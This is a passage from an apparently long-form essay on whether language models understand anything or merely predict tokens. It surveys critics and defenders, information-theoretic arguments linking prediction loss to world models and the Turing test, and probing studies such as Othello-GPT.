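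In other cases people know the answer but don't write it down. According to a contributor to Leiter Reports, law professors find that language models decide cases more like law students than like judges. The proposed explanation is that models train on written decisions, which often leave out the judges' actual reasons. We should expect this kind of failure if the borrowed-intelligence argument is right. But law students have the same trouble for the same reason, and nobody calls their legal reasoning a trick. The example is good evidence that a model's knowledge is limited to what people publish, but it is little evidence about whether the model reasons with that knowledge.

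### Blurry copies

In 2023 the science-fiction writer Ted Chiang compared ChatGPT to a blurry JPEG, a compressed image that has lost some of its detail. He described how a German construction company's photocopier printed the same floor area for three rooms of different sizes. To save memory, the copier stored similar-looking patches of an image once and reused them. The copies were sharp, so the wrong numbers were easy to miss.

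Chiang thought that a language model stores a compressed copy of the web. It has too little room for the exact text, so it keeps an approximation and rebuilds sentences from that. This would explain why models state falsehoods so fluently. It would also explain why they seem to understand what they write. Students who put a textbook into their own words have usually understood it, so we may assume the same of a model, even though it paraphrases because it can't quote. Chiang conceded that the best way to compress some kinds of text is to understand them. For example, a file full of sums takes up far less space if you know arithmetic. He thought the models of the time didn't understand arithmetic, because they did badly at sums with large numbers.

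The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati calls what models do "approximate retrieval". A model assembles a completion that resembles many things it has seen, rather than returning a matching record as a database does. His evidence includes puzzles about stacking blocks, of which GPT-4 solved about 30 per cent. It solved far fewer when he renamed the objects and actions but kept the logic the same, which is hard to explain if the model was reasoning about the blocks. But when his group tested OpenAI's o1 in 2024, it solved roughly half of the renamed puzzles, so the early result doesn't apply to all language models.

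Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, attributed the failures to "a lack of cognitive models of the world" and said that newer models improved mainly because they had more data about how people use words (quoted in Grunewald, 2023, *Against LLM Reductionism*). More recently, he has focused on how models reach their answers. *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, describes an experiment in which people and language models rated the reliability of news sources. Their final classifications often agreed. But when the evidence was thin or conflicting, people tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgement, while the models gave confident ratings even when they were told that the matter was uncertain.

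This is better evidence than a list of silly mistakes because it shows a difference that isn't visible in the final answers. But it directly shows only that models judge uncertainty badly. People can be overconfident too, and we would have to look inside a model to learn whether its verdicts came from stored associations or from some picture of the news source.

Words like "retrieval" and "blending" can also describe very different abilities. A model that paraphrases an encyclopedia is retrieving, but it is less clear whether a model is retrieving when it applies a known method of proof to a theorem that nobody has proved. Quattrociocchi and colleagues come close to saying it is. Models have reportedly solved open problems from the list left by the mathematician Paul Erdős, and they attribute these successes to rapid searching and recombining of existing techniques. Most human mathematicians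 also work by recombining existing techniques, so this description alone isn't enough to distinguish a trick from mathematics. Grunewald accepts that models match patterns and rephrase the web "in a sense", but objects when people infer from this that a model can't learn a general method or cope with unfamiliar input.

Contributors to Leiter Reports tried to separate trickery from intelligence using the mathematical distinction between interpolation, which fills in values between known examples, and extrapolation, which goes beyond them. One contributor thinks there are strong theoretical reasons to believe that language models only interpolate, but adds that most human thinking, including most science, is interpolation too. Another doubts that the distinction applies at all. Text can vary in so many ways at once that almost any new input falls outside the range of the examples, and nobody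 knows exactly which examples the training text contained. If so, calling models interpolators won't help us predict which questions they will get wrong.

### A technology like print

In a 2025 article in *Science*, the political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argue that people should stop treating large models as agents that can think or trick people. They see the models as a cultural and social technology, like writing, print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. The price of copper, for example, condenses what thousands of miners, manufacturers and traders know into a single number, though a price can't understand copper. A language model similarly condenses a written culture into something people can question.

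The comparison explains the models' breadth without assuming that they have minds. It also raises practical questions that tend to get lost in the debate over intelligence, such as how the models will change the incentives of the people who write the text they depend on.

Describing a language model as a way of transmitting culture doesn't settle whether it is a cheap trick, since a method can be one even if nobody means to deceive. A printed encyclopedia doesn't qualify because it can't answer a question about the contract you drafted this morning, but a language model can, so we can still ask what abilities it uses to do so. Transmitting culture doesn't exclude thinking either, since teachers and translators do both. To show that a model only transmits, Farrell and his co-authors need evidence about what it can do with the material, as do the critics who call it a conduit.

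### From "it only predicts tokens" to "it understands nothing"

Many people who dismiss language models skip these arguments and reason only that a model can't understand anything because it just predicts the next token. Aaronson has mocked this habit as "justaism" (pronounced "just-a-ism"), because these people say that a model is just a next-token predictor, or just a function approximator, and consider the matter settled.

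Hussain and colleagues answer with a parody in which people, because evolution selected them for leaving descendants, are "just next-child producers" and presumably can't think either. Like the critics' argument, the parody wrongly assumes that a simple objective must produce a simple system. The researchers admit that the comparison is imperfect, since our ancestors' surroundings may have been richer than online text. They also point out that models no longer learn only by predicting text, because of post-training, although prediction still uses most of the data and computing power.

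Grunewald adds that what a process selects for is different from what its products do. Evolution selects for reproduction, but people use contraception, which would be strange if their only aim were to reproduce. He also imagines breeding chimpanzees for a trillion years by letting only the best next-word predictors reproduce. Any new ability that improved their guesses would spread. Early winners might just choose "the" very often. Later ones would learn that "Eiffel Tower" goes with "Paris", then some grammar, and eventually, he speculates, mathematics and the habits of the people who wrote the texts.

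The comparison with evolution shows that the inference is invalid, but not that its conclusion is false. Evolution selects bacteria for reproduction too. A simple objective can produce a mind or a bacterium, so nobody can tell from the objective alone which it has produced. Hussain and colleagues accept this limit and offer no positive case that models think. They exempt Bender and Koller from the charge of justaism because the two specify, in their octopus argument, what the models supposedly lack.

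Grzankowski and colleagues, two of whom work at Google, take the inference apart more systematically. Suppose a critic says that next-token prediction already explains everything a model does, so there is no need to mention understanding. They reply that this works only if two conditions hold:

- **The explanations compete.** A woman raised her arm because she wanted to vote, and also because certain neurons fired. Most people see no conflict there. Nor is there an obvious conflict between predicting tokens and reasoning. To predict the word after "All men are mortal, Socrates is a man, therefore Socrates is", a system has to complete a piece of logic, and it might learn to do so by reasoning.
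- **The simpler explanation is better.** "It predicts the next token" fits every possible output, right or wrong, so it gives no hint of which tasks a model will fail. "It can keep track of what other people believe" is a riskier claim, because it implies success on a whole family of related tests.

Grzankowski and colleagues think that the explanations do compete in one case, when a model says that it feels pain. The many descriptions of pain in its training text plausibly explain that sentence completely. They see no such conflict for most abilities, even though proofs in logic also have precedents in the training text. The difference is presumably that anyone can check a proof, and copying other people's words won't reliably produce a valid proof of something new, though it is enough to produce a report of pain.

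A better argument against the models is based on their failures. A pupil who does well on her tutor's arithmetic tests but no better than chance on everyone else's has probably memorized the tutor's questions. Critics say the same of a model that solves a familiar puzzle but fails when someone changes a detail. In an old riddle, a boy and his father are in a crash that kills the father, and a surgeon refuses to operate on the boy because "that boy is my son". The answer is that the surgeon is the boy's mother. Models often gave that answer even when the riddle was changed so that the mother had died instead of the father.

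Grzankowski and colleagues accept this form of argument but warn against drawing quick conclusions from it. People make similar mistakes. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most answer "two", although the Ark was Noah's. Other failures have more to do with the input than with reasoning. Models had trouble counting the letters in "strawberry", for example, because they receive the word as a few tokens rather than as separate letters. These replies are fair for isolated failures, but they wouldn't apply to a model that failed whenever someone changed a familiar problem, because the pupil who memorized the answers would fail in the same way.

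Grzankowski and colleagues think it is reasonable to credit models with beliefs and knowledge in a lean sense, but that we should be much more careful about crediting them with consciousness. They mean beliefs and knowledge as internal states that represent something and guide behaviour accordingly. Researchers have to find out whether any particular model has such states.

### The claim in *Nature*

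In a February 2026 comment in *Nature*, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, the philosophers Eddy Keming Chen and David Danks, the computer scientist Mikhail Belkin and the linguist Leon Bergen answer yes. According to Johnson, writing for the University of California, they take general intelligence to require breadth across many domains and real strength within them, but not perfection, a human way of thinking, or mastery of everything, which no person has either.

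They sort the evidence into three tiers. The lowest requires adequate conversation, and the next requires gold medals at academic olympiads and the ability to solve doctoral-level problems in several fields. They think the leading models have met both. The top tier requires revolutionary scientific discoveries, which hardly any people make.

*Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, quotes some of their replies to critics. They argue that we don't look inside other people's heads to check that they understand, so we shouldn't need to look inside machines either. A system has a world model if it can predict what would happen if things were different. It needs no goals of its own, since an oracle that answered every question correctly would be intelligent even if it only spoke when asked. It can also do without a working body, as Stephen Hawking largely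 did.

Critics immediately objected to the definition by Chen and his co-authors, which starts from a system that can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can. The philosopher Daniel Story pointed out on Daily Nous that they use humans as the standard but call it biased to count tasks involving movement. *Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects that human-level intelligence is a mixed collection of abilities, so the answer to their question is yes in one sense and no in another. Tenenbaum (2026), in *Language Is Not All You Need*, also argues that intelligence involves far more than language, and points to young children.

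Critics also thought that Chen and his co-authors had dismissed the difference in learning too quickly, since models need vastly more text than a child hears. In their comment, Chen and his co-authors argue that a chess master who took ten years to reach that level is as good as one who took a single year. The philosopher Elisa Freschi objects that the gap is so large that the child must be recognizing patterns while the model relies on sheer quantity. The chess comparison addresses how well the masters play, but Freschi's objection is about how the child and the model do what they do. A huge training set is also more likely to contain something very close to the test.

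In a shorter reply in *Nature*, Quattrociocchi and colleagues say that general intelligence originally meant flexible performance in new situations, and that benchmark scores are poor evidence of it because developers train for the benchmarks. They cite the economist Daron Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66 per cent over ten years. That figure is a weak guide to intelligence because it also depends on how fast businesses adopt AI. They also say that models reason poorly over long tasks, but this describes the models of early 2026, and new models can make it out of date within months.

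The other published objections don't depend on how well models perform. Feser (2026), in *No, AI does not have human-level intelligence*, compares models to stage magicians. We know that even the best magic show isn't real magic because we know what kind of methods magicians use. Similarly, he says, computers respond only to the physical shape of symbols and never to their meaning, so better programs just produce better simulations.

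One difficulty with Feser's argument is that neurons also respond only to physical and chemical signals. Feser can accept this because he believes that the human intellect isn't material, but readers who think that brains do the thinking can't use his argument without also ruling out human understanding. Another difficulty is that nothing a model did could count as evidence against his conclusion, because he calls it a conceptual point about the nature of the methods.

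Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, a letter to *Nature*, says that Chen and his co-authors wrongly treat people and models as two black boxes. Engineers built language models to predict tokens, so Vannacci thinks we can explain their behaviour without assuming that they are intelligent. We have no such alternative explanation for people, because nobody fully understands how human minds work. Vannacci would accept that a machine is intelligent only if its known mechanism couldn't fully account for its behaviour.

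No computer could meet that condition, however intelligent it was, because its program always accounts for its output. By the same standard, a complete neuroscience would prove that people aren't intelligent. Vannacci also overstates what engineers know. Keller and Eisenmann use the neuroscientist David Marr's distinction between the problem a system solves, the procedure it follows and the hardware it runs on. Engineers chose the training problem, and they understand the hardware and the matrix multiplications. They mostly don't know what procedure the billions of trained numbers carry out, and the dispute about understanding concerns that procedure. Bergen himself says of the models that "we do not understand why we were successful".

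Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, raised a more serious problem on Daily Nous. He begins with a lookup table like Block's and says that language models are proof that an unintelligent system can give mostly good answers without being bigger than the universe. His argument assumes that language models are unintelligent, which is the point in dispute.

But he also gives an analogy that doesn't need the assumption. In a grocery store, a glance is enough to tell that an apple is real. If you learn that many people have spent years making fake apples, a glance is no longer enough, and looking more closely isn't prejudice. Fluent, knowledgeable conversation is good evidence of intelligence in a person because we know of no other way an unaided person could produce it. It is weaker evidence in a machine that engineers trained to continue human writing. How much weaker depends on how likely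 such a machine would be to converse this well without any understanding, and neither Maudlin nor Chen and his co-authors can say how likely that is.

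## Why might predicting human text require a model of the world?

The usual answer to the critics is that predicting human writing well requires knowing what it is about. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, gave the best-known version of this argument in March 2023, in a conversation with Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company NVIDIA. They recorded it the day after OpenAI released GPT-4, according to NVIDIA's *AI Opener* (2023).

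In the transcript *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), Sutskever asks Huang to imagine a detective novel with a complicated plot and many clues. On the last page, the detective gathers everybody, promises to reveal who committed the crime, and says "that person's name is". A reader who can predict the next word has presumably solved the mystery. Sutskever calls text "a projection of the world" and argues that a network can only compress text very well by learning some representation of the process that produced it, including people's hopes and motives.

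The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel suggested to Ilya Sutskever that next-token prediction might match human performance but never surpass it. Sutskever disagreed because he thought a good enough network could work out from ordinary people's writing how an imaginary person with far greater ability would behave.

Geoffrey Hinton, Sutskever's former teacher and a pioneer of neural networks, told the CBS programme *60 Minutes* in October 2023 that you have to be really intelligent to predict the next word really accurately. He gave GPT-4 a puzzle about a house with white, blue and yellow rooms. Yellow paint fades to white within a year, and the owner wants every room to be white in two years. GPT-4 advised repainting only the blue rooms.

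Both arguments depend on the words "really well" and "really accurately". A language model might name the culprit because its training text included reviews of the novel, or because it had learned that the least likely suspect is often guilty. It might also divide its probability among five suspects and incur a moderate loss. So it matters how accurate predictions must be before only a model of the world could produce them.

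### The last fraction of a bit

In *The Scaling Hypothesis* (2020), Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, describes how a model learns to predict text one character at a time, with rough figures for its loss at each stage.

| What the model has learned | Loss in bits per character |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 8 |
| How common each letter is, and where spaces fall | 5 |
| Spelling and punctuation | 3 to 4 |
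| Which words tend to occur together | Just under 3 |
| Sentences that begin to make sense | 2 |
| Passages that sound human for a few sentences | 1 to 2 |
| (A person guessing the same text) | 0.7 |

Most of the improvement in prediction comes from things nobody would call intelligent. Branwen considers the sentence "Janelle ate some ice cream, because she likes sweet things like ice cream". A model that doesn't understand gender pronouns and guesses between "he" and "she" at random loses one bit on that word, or only about 0.014 bits per character over the sentence's 73 characters. Forgetting that a character in a story has died adds far less to the average loss, because the model seldom has a chance to make that mistake.

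He concludes that once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common phrases, it can only improve its predictions by getting harder things right, such as what happens to ice cream in a freezer or what each guest at a dinner is plotting.

A model could memorize these things instead. Branwen admits that memorizing is easier at first, because a network can store tens of thousands of sums in the space a general method of addition would need. But the web contains far more sums than that, so as the training text grows, predicting them with a general method eventually takes less space than memorizing them.

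Branwen himself didn't find the argument convincing before GPT-3. He thought it felt like a magic trick, since many algorithms would be intelligent in theory if run on a computer bigger than the universe. Learning to reason from text might have required more text than exists, or networks might have used all their capacity on surface details. GPT-3 changed his mind because it could learn new tasks from a few examples in the prompt, though nobody had trained it to do so.

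### Predicting a writer and being one

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of AI, argues in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* (2023) that a model trained on human text can become more capable than the people who wrote it, because predicting text can be harder than writing it. Suppose a web page lists numbers, each followed by its two prime factors. Whoever wrote the page picked 89 and 97 and multiplied them, which is easy. A reader trying to predict what follows 8,633 has to find the factors, which is harder, and for very large primes nobody knows a practical way to do it.

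Much ordinary text is also harder to predict than to write. Scientists only have to report how an experiment turned out, but a program predicting their results section has to foresee the outcome. AGI Friday's *The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* gives the example of doctors writing up cases of a new disease that they don't understand at all. They can still describe each patient accurately, but a program predicting their notes would benefit from understanding the disease.

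Yudkowsky goes further and calls it a mathematical truth that the models' training task is harder than being a human. Several commenters objected. One pointed out that a task like prediction has no fixed difficulty until somebody specifies how well the predictor must do. People also face tasks they could always do better, including predicting what they will see next. His defenders read him as making the more modest claim that the training objective still rewards improvement after a model reaches human ability, and the commenters mostly accept that.

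But a model may not acquire every ability that training rewards. Yudkowsky doesn't expect any language model to factor the largest numbers on his list. Instead, the model will spread its probability over many digits, which gives it a high loss on those digits but doesn't stop it from predicting other text.

### Splitting the loss

The cross-entropy loss can be split into a part that no model can avoid and a part that measures the model's own shortcomings. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability with which people really continue a text with *x*, and *q*(*x*) the probability that the model gives to *x*. Adding and subtracting the same term gives

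$$-\sum_x p(x)\log q(x) \;=\; -\sum_x p(x)\log p(x) \;+\; \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}$$

The left side is the model's average loss. The first term on the right is the entropy of the text, which depends only on how varied people's choices are. The second is the model's divergence from the text, which is never negative and is zero only when the model's probabilities are exactly right.

In the "dogs chase" example, the entropy of people's continuations is 1.5 bits. The model that puts 98 per cent on "cats" has a loss of about 3.34 bits, so its divergence is about 1.84 bits.

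A model's total loss on a text, measured in bits, is also roughly the length of the file the model can compress that text into. All possible texts can be laid out along a line from 0 to 1, each taking up a stretch as long as its probability. To store a text, a program writes down a binary fraction that falls inside its stretch, and the same model can later turn the fraction back into the text. "Dogs chase cats", with a probability of 1/1024, has a total loss of 10 bits and needs about 10 binary digits. Unlike Chiang's blurry JPEG, this compression recovers every word exactly, as long as the model is available to decode the file.

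Training reduces the divergence, but nobody can measure it directly because nobody knows the entropy of English. Claude Shannon had people guess texts letter by letter and estimated the entropy at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per character. The researchers behind Chinchilla, a 2022 language model, fitted a curve to the losses of many networks. Liu (2024) calculates in *Predicting AGI by the Turing Test* that this curve approaches about 0.54 bits per character.

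Liu also explains why such estimates are uncertain. A long run of digits from deep inside π looks random, so a predictor that doesn't recognize it will estimate the maximum entropy. The digits' true entropy is zero, since a short program can produce all of them. For the same reason, when a model stops improving, its remaining loss may come from real unpredictability in what people write or from a pattern the model has missed.

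### Mahoney's result

The computer scientist Matt Mahoney, in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, connects prediction with the imitation game. Suppose a machine can compute *P*(*s*), the probability that any given stretch of human dialogue *s* would occur. When the judge asks a question *q*, the machine can work out the probability that a person would give the answer *a*:

$$P(a \mid q) = \frac{P(qa)}{P(q)}$$

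Here *qa* is the question followed by the answer. The machine draws its answer according to these probabilities, and at the next turn it does the same with the whole conversation so far in place of *q*. Its replies then have the same distribution as a person's, so the divergence is zero. Even a judge with unlimited time and a perfect knowledge of statistics can do no better than guess.

Mahoney assumes that the judge and the human contestant would answer questions the same way, and that the judge notices any answer that differs from what the judge would say. He argues that dropping either assumption only helps the machine, because judges who expect people to differ, or who overlook odd answers, are easier to satisfy.

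The proof also requires *P* to cover people playing the imitation game and to be correct for every question a judge might invent. Hardly any of the text on the web comes from such games. In *Tests of Machine Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) restate the result for a machine that compresses a very large collection of dialogue extremely well, but object that it isn't clear how easily a powerful compressor would become a general-purpose AI.

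Mahoney suspects that text can contain enough information to learn anything a judge can test in words. A blind person, for example, can say what colour the sky is because somebody told them. Swimming can't be learned in words, but it isn't a counterexample because a judge can't test it in a typed conversation.

So perfect prediction is enough to win the imitation game, but Mahoney (1999) showed in *Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* that it isn't necessary. Suppose 70 per cent of people say that roses are red, 20 per cent say pink and 10 per cent say white, and the judge picks as human whichever player's answers are less surprising. A person's answer surprises the judge by 1.16 bits on average. A machine that always answers "red" surprises the judge by only 0.51 bits, so it beats the person even though it predicts people badly. The high win rates that Jones and Bergen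 measured therefore don't prove that GPT-4.5 is close to a perfect predictor.

### How close is close enough?

No real model has zero divergence, so Mahoney's result is only useful if a model that is nearly perfect is also nearly impossible to detect. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, supplies a guarantee of this kind. Suppose a judge sees one reply, which is equally likely to come from a person or a machine. If the machine's total divergence over the reply is *D*, then

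$$\text{judge's accuracy} \;\le\; \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\sqrt{\frac{D}{2}}$$

Here *D* is in nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms (one nat is about 1.44 bits). Divergence adds up over tokens. At 0.0001 nats per token, a 500-token reply has a total divergence of 0.05 nats. The square root in the formula is then about 0.158, so even the best possible judge is right at most 58 per cent of the time. At 0.01 nats per token, the total is 5 nats and the formula gives a limit above 100 per cent, so it rules nothing out. The sharper Bretagnolle–Huber inequality gives a limit of 99.8 per cent.

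Liu addresses the same question by estimating how long a machine could pass as human. An ideal judge, who knows both the human's and the machine's token probabilities exactly, updates the odds after each token and stops when they reach 10 to 1. The average number of tokens this takes is about ln 10, or 2.3, divided by the divergence per token.

| Divergence per token (nats) | Total over 500 tokens | Pinsker's limit on accuracy | Tokens until an ideal judge decides |
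|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.05 | 58% | 23,000 |
| 0.001 | 0.5 | 75% | 2,300 |
| 0.01 | 5 | None | 230 |
| 0.14 (Liu's estimate for GPT-4) | 70 | None | 16 |

Liu's figure for GPT-4 is rough. It combines an outside estimate of the computing power used in training with the curve for Chinchilla, and it applies to average text rather than chat. If it is approximately right, an ideal judge would identify GPT-4 within a sentence or two. In *Human or Not?*, a 2023 online game with two-minute chats, people were right 60 to 70 per cent of the time, and Liu calculates that they extracted information five to fourteen times more slowly than an ideal judge would. Language models can therefore be far from perfect and still go undetected, mainly because people are bad at noticing statistical differences.

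The guarantee is also weak because it concerns typical questions, and a judge can ask unusual ones. The divergence could average 0.05 nats per reply and still be 50 nats on a kind of question that makes up one in a thousand. A judge who knew which kind to ask would identify the machine at once.

### What the theorems add

The simplest argument that a perfect predictor of human text must represent something about the world is that it has to respond to every difference in the earlier text that affects what people write next. If two openings of a story lead people to continue in different ways, a model that predicts the same continuations for both is wrong about at least one. For example, if a detective mentions who was in the room when the lights went out two hundred pages earlier, the model's predictions have to depend on who was there. A perfect predictor might still do this without representing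 anything about the world.

Block's lookup table, with probabilities in place of fixed replies, would also meet this requirement, since it treats every past separately. The argument counts against the trick view only when combined with the limits on storage. A compact predictor has to group pasts that have the same consequences, and these groups then correspond to facts about the story.

Shai, Marzen and colleagues (2024) tested a precise form of this idea in *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream*. (The transformer is the type of network behind current language models.) One of their text sources repeatedly produces two random bits, then a third that is 1 if the first two differ and 0 if they match. An observer who starts reading partway through doesn't know their place in this cycle and must infer it from the bits seen so far. A belief state is the set of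 probabilities the observer assigns to the source's hidden states.

If a source produces bits in a repeating cycle where the second bit is random but the third depends on the first, a predictor needs to retain the first bit even though it doesn't help predict the second. Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on sources like this and found that they could recover belief states, the probabilities an ideal predictor would assign to the source's hidden states, from the networks' internal activity with a linear formula. The networks distinguished between belief states that imply the same prediction for the next token but different predictions for later ones. For another source, with three hidden states, the belief states should in theory form a fractal inside a triangle, and the researchers found the same pattern in the network's activity.

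This is strong evidence that next-token training can produce more than a table of likely next tokens. But the sources had only a few hidden states, the rules never changed, and the networks came close to the best possible loss. The hidden state behind a web page includes its author's knowledge, mood and purpose, and no network could track all of that exactly.

In *Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model*, Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen (2022) proved that a perfect language model's probabilities can be used to work out which sentences entail which. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is, as "Kim owns a poodle" entails "Kim owns a dog". The theorem assumes that writers are truthful, try to be informative and avoid redundancy. Such writers would rarely add "Kim owns a dog" after "Kim owns a poodle", for the same reason that they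 would rarely say "Kim owns a dog" twice. Someone with access to the model's probabilities could identify entailments by comparing how unlikely the second sentence is in each case, without any experience of the things the sentences describe.

This contradicts the strongest reading of Bender and Koller's claim, which is that text contains no information about meaning. They could reply that a relation between sentences is still not a relation between a sentence and something in the world, such as a poodle.

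The assumption about redundancy turned out to be wrong for real writing. In a 2024 follow-up, *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, Merrill, Wu and colleagues tried a similar test on actual language models. The test detected entailment well above chance on many datasets, but in the opposite direction from the one the theorem predicted. People often write a sentence that follows from the one before, for instance when they explain or sum up.

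Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) study action instead of prediction in *General Agents Contain World Models*. They prove that if an agent can pursue a wide range of many-step goals nearly as well as possible, anyone can reconstruct the rules of its environment from its choices. Suppose a lever sometimes opens a door. An experimenter asks the agent to choose between two goals, to have the door open at most 30 times in 100 pulls or more than 30 times, and designs the task so that the agent's first move shows its choice. By varying the threshold of 30 and noting where the agent's choice switches, the experimenter can estimate how often the lever works. The estimate gets more accurate as the agent gets better and its goals take more steps. This reconstruction is not possible in general for agents that only look one step ahead.

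The theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states and fixed rules, all visible to the agent. A chatbot's situation is very different, although the result becomes more relevant as models carry out long tasks. The theorem also uses "contain" in a weak sense. The experimenter could reconstruct the rules even from a giant lookup table of good moves, so the theorem doesn't show that the agent has a separate internal structure that tracks the world and guides its choices.

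### One token in 100,000

Nearly all of these results concern a perfect or nearly perfect predictor, and critics can accept them all while denying that real models are close enough for them to matter. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a calculation that the writer carried out. A model that can't calculate gives the right answer a probability of about 5 per cent, which costs it 3 nats. Learning to calculate would save those 3 nats, but spread over all the text the average loss would fall by only

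$$\frac{3}{100{,}000} = 0.00003 \text{ nats per token}$$

That is less than a third of the divergence in the top row of the table. A model could meet that extremely strict standard and still be unable to calculate at all. A judge could discover this quickly by asking for a few sums, but not by looking only at the average loss.

Sutskever's detective novel has the same problem. If the model can only narrow the culprit down to five suspects, it loses 1.6 nats on the name. In a novel of 100,000 tokens, that comes to 0.000016 nats per token, so predicting the name perfectly would barely improve the model's score for the book, even though doing so is supposed to require understanding the whole book.

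But a small average saving per token becomes large over a whole training set. In ten trillion tokens, 100 million would be answers to calculations, and predicting them correctly would save 300 million nats, or about 54 megabytes of compressed text. A general method of arithmetic takes up far less space than that, so a learner that looked for the shortest overall description of its training text would include one.

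Training reduces the loss a little at a time through small adjustments rather than searching for the shortest description, and this may make rules of thumb easier to reach. For 7,432 × 6,918, the last digit must be 6 because 2 × 8 is 16, and rounding the two numbers shows that the product is about 51 million. These heuristics give three of the eight digits in 51,414,576 without the full multiplication. The theorems don't cover whether a network then learns to compute the other five, which depends on its size, its data and the training procedure.

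Mahoney limited his compression contest to one gigabyte of Wikipedia partly because he thought a much larger collection would let programs estimate how likely a sentence was by counting, rather than by applying rules of grammar and meaning. Developers now train language models on thousands of times more text. Branwen thinks more text makes memorizing hopeless and forces a model to find the general method. Both can be right about different sentences, because counting works better for common phrases as the amount of text grows but still fails on sums or plots that nobody has written before.

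Even a perfect predictor of human text wouldn't necessarily have a correct picture of the world. Different worlds could produce the same text, and if a fact never affects what anyone writes, representing it doesn't improve a model's predictions. For much of the twentieth century, doctors blamed stomach ulcers mainly on stress and acid, although a bacterium causes most of them. A perfect predictor of their textbooks would have reproduced the doctors' explanation. Yudkowsky notes that models learn to predict human errors. To do that well, a model needs to represent what people believe, and it needs to represent the world itself only where the world explains what they write.

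Sutskever has since become more cautious about what pre-training achieves. In November 2025 he told Patel, in *Ilya Sutskever*, that the models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He still described the training data as the whole world as people project it onto text. But he found it very hard to tell how a model relies on that data, and said that a teenager who has seen only a tiny fraction of it knows much less than a model does, but somehow knows it more deeply.

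### Compression and test scores

Models that predict text better usually do better on tests. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, measured how well 31 publicly available models compressed web pages, computer code and mathematics papers chosen to be too new for the models' training sets. They compared the results with the models' average scores on twelve benchmarks of knowledge, programming and mathematical reasoning. In each of the three areas the correlation was about −0.95, which is negative because a model that predicts better needs fewer bits. Compression therefore accounts for about 90 per cent of the variation in average scores, even though the models came from different organizations and differed in size and training data.

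Huang and colleagues' result makes it hard to argue that prediction is unrelated to ability. But it doesn't show that models solve the benchmark problems by modelling the world, since larger networks with better training data might compress text better and also have more heuristics to draw on. The researchers left out poorly trained models because their scores were too noisy. They also left post-trained assistants out of the main comparison, because further training stops a model from being a general predictor of text. Their findings therefore have limited relevance to the leading systems of 2026.

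Later work has found the relationship less dependable for forecasting. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025), Lourie, Hu and Cho reanalysed earlier data and found that scores on particular tasks improved predictably with scale in only 39 per cent of cases. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), a blog post, notes that there are clear laws for how loss falls on a fixed kind of text as models and datasets grow, but that people often talk as if equally clear laws covered everything else. Interconnects' *How scaling changes model behavior* suggests one reason why a model's usefulness can improve much more than its loss: a tiny improvement in loss may be very valuable if it falls on the few tokens that the model still gets wrong.

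Two models can even have the same loss and different abilities. Hong Liu, Xie and colleagues showed this in *Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022), using simplified artificial datasets for which they knew the lowest possible loss. They trained several networks to that loss and then adapted them to new tasks. The larger networks did better, as did those that had kept training after their loss stopped falling. All the networks had the same loss, which is the only measure pre-training uses, so whatever made some of them better had to be a difference in how they worked inside.

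## What do networks learn when they predict records of a world we fully know?

To learn whether a predictor models its subject, researchers have to examine more than its loss. This is hard with a model trained on the web, because nobody can write down the true state of everything the web describes. Several groups have therefore trained small networks on records of worlds they know completely, such as the moves in a board game or a taxi's turns through a city. The network receives only the record, but the researchers can check what it has learned against the actual board or street map.

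"World model" has meant several things in this work, and each needs its own test:

- **Decoding:** can an internal probe, a small classifier trained on the network's activity, read off the true state of the world?
- **Use:** if researchers change that activity in a causal intervention, does the output change as it should?
- **Coherence:** does the network allow the same continuations after two histories that lead to the same state, and different ones after histories that don't?
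- **Transfer:** does the network rely on the state when it learns a new task about the same world?

### Othello from move lists

In the board game Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Every move must trap a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own, and the trapped discs change colour. A list of moves names only the squares where the players put new discs, so anyone who wants to know which moves are legal has to work out the current colours of the discs.

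Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained Othello-GPT, a small eight-layer GPT, on lists of Othello moves. Its vocabulary has 60 tokens, one for each square that starts empty. The researchers gave it no description of the board or of which squares are neighbours. They trained one copy on 20 million games of random legal moves and another on roughly 110,000 championship games. In games not used for training, the top prediction was an illegal move 0.01 per cent of the time for the copy trained on random games, 5.17 per cent for the championship copy and 93.29 per cent for an untrained network.

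To rule out memorization, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves, removed every game that began with it (a quarter of all possible games), and trained a new copy of the network on the rest. Its error rate was still only 0.02 per cent.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activity. A linear probe, which only adds up weighted activity, got at least 20 per cent of the squares wrong. A two-layer probe got 1.7 per cent wrong in the copy trained on random games and 9.4 per cent wrong in the championship copy. The same kind of probe got over 25 per cent wrong in an untrained network, so training must have made the board much easier to read. This comparison was needed because a two-layer probe can do some computing of its own, and might have worked out the board from the traces of the moves that even an untrained network's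 activity contains.

The probe classifies 98.3 per cent of squares correctly, but if its errors were independent, it would get all 64 right on only about a third of boards.

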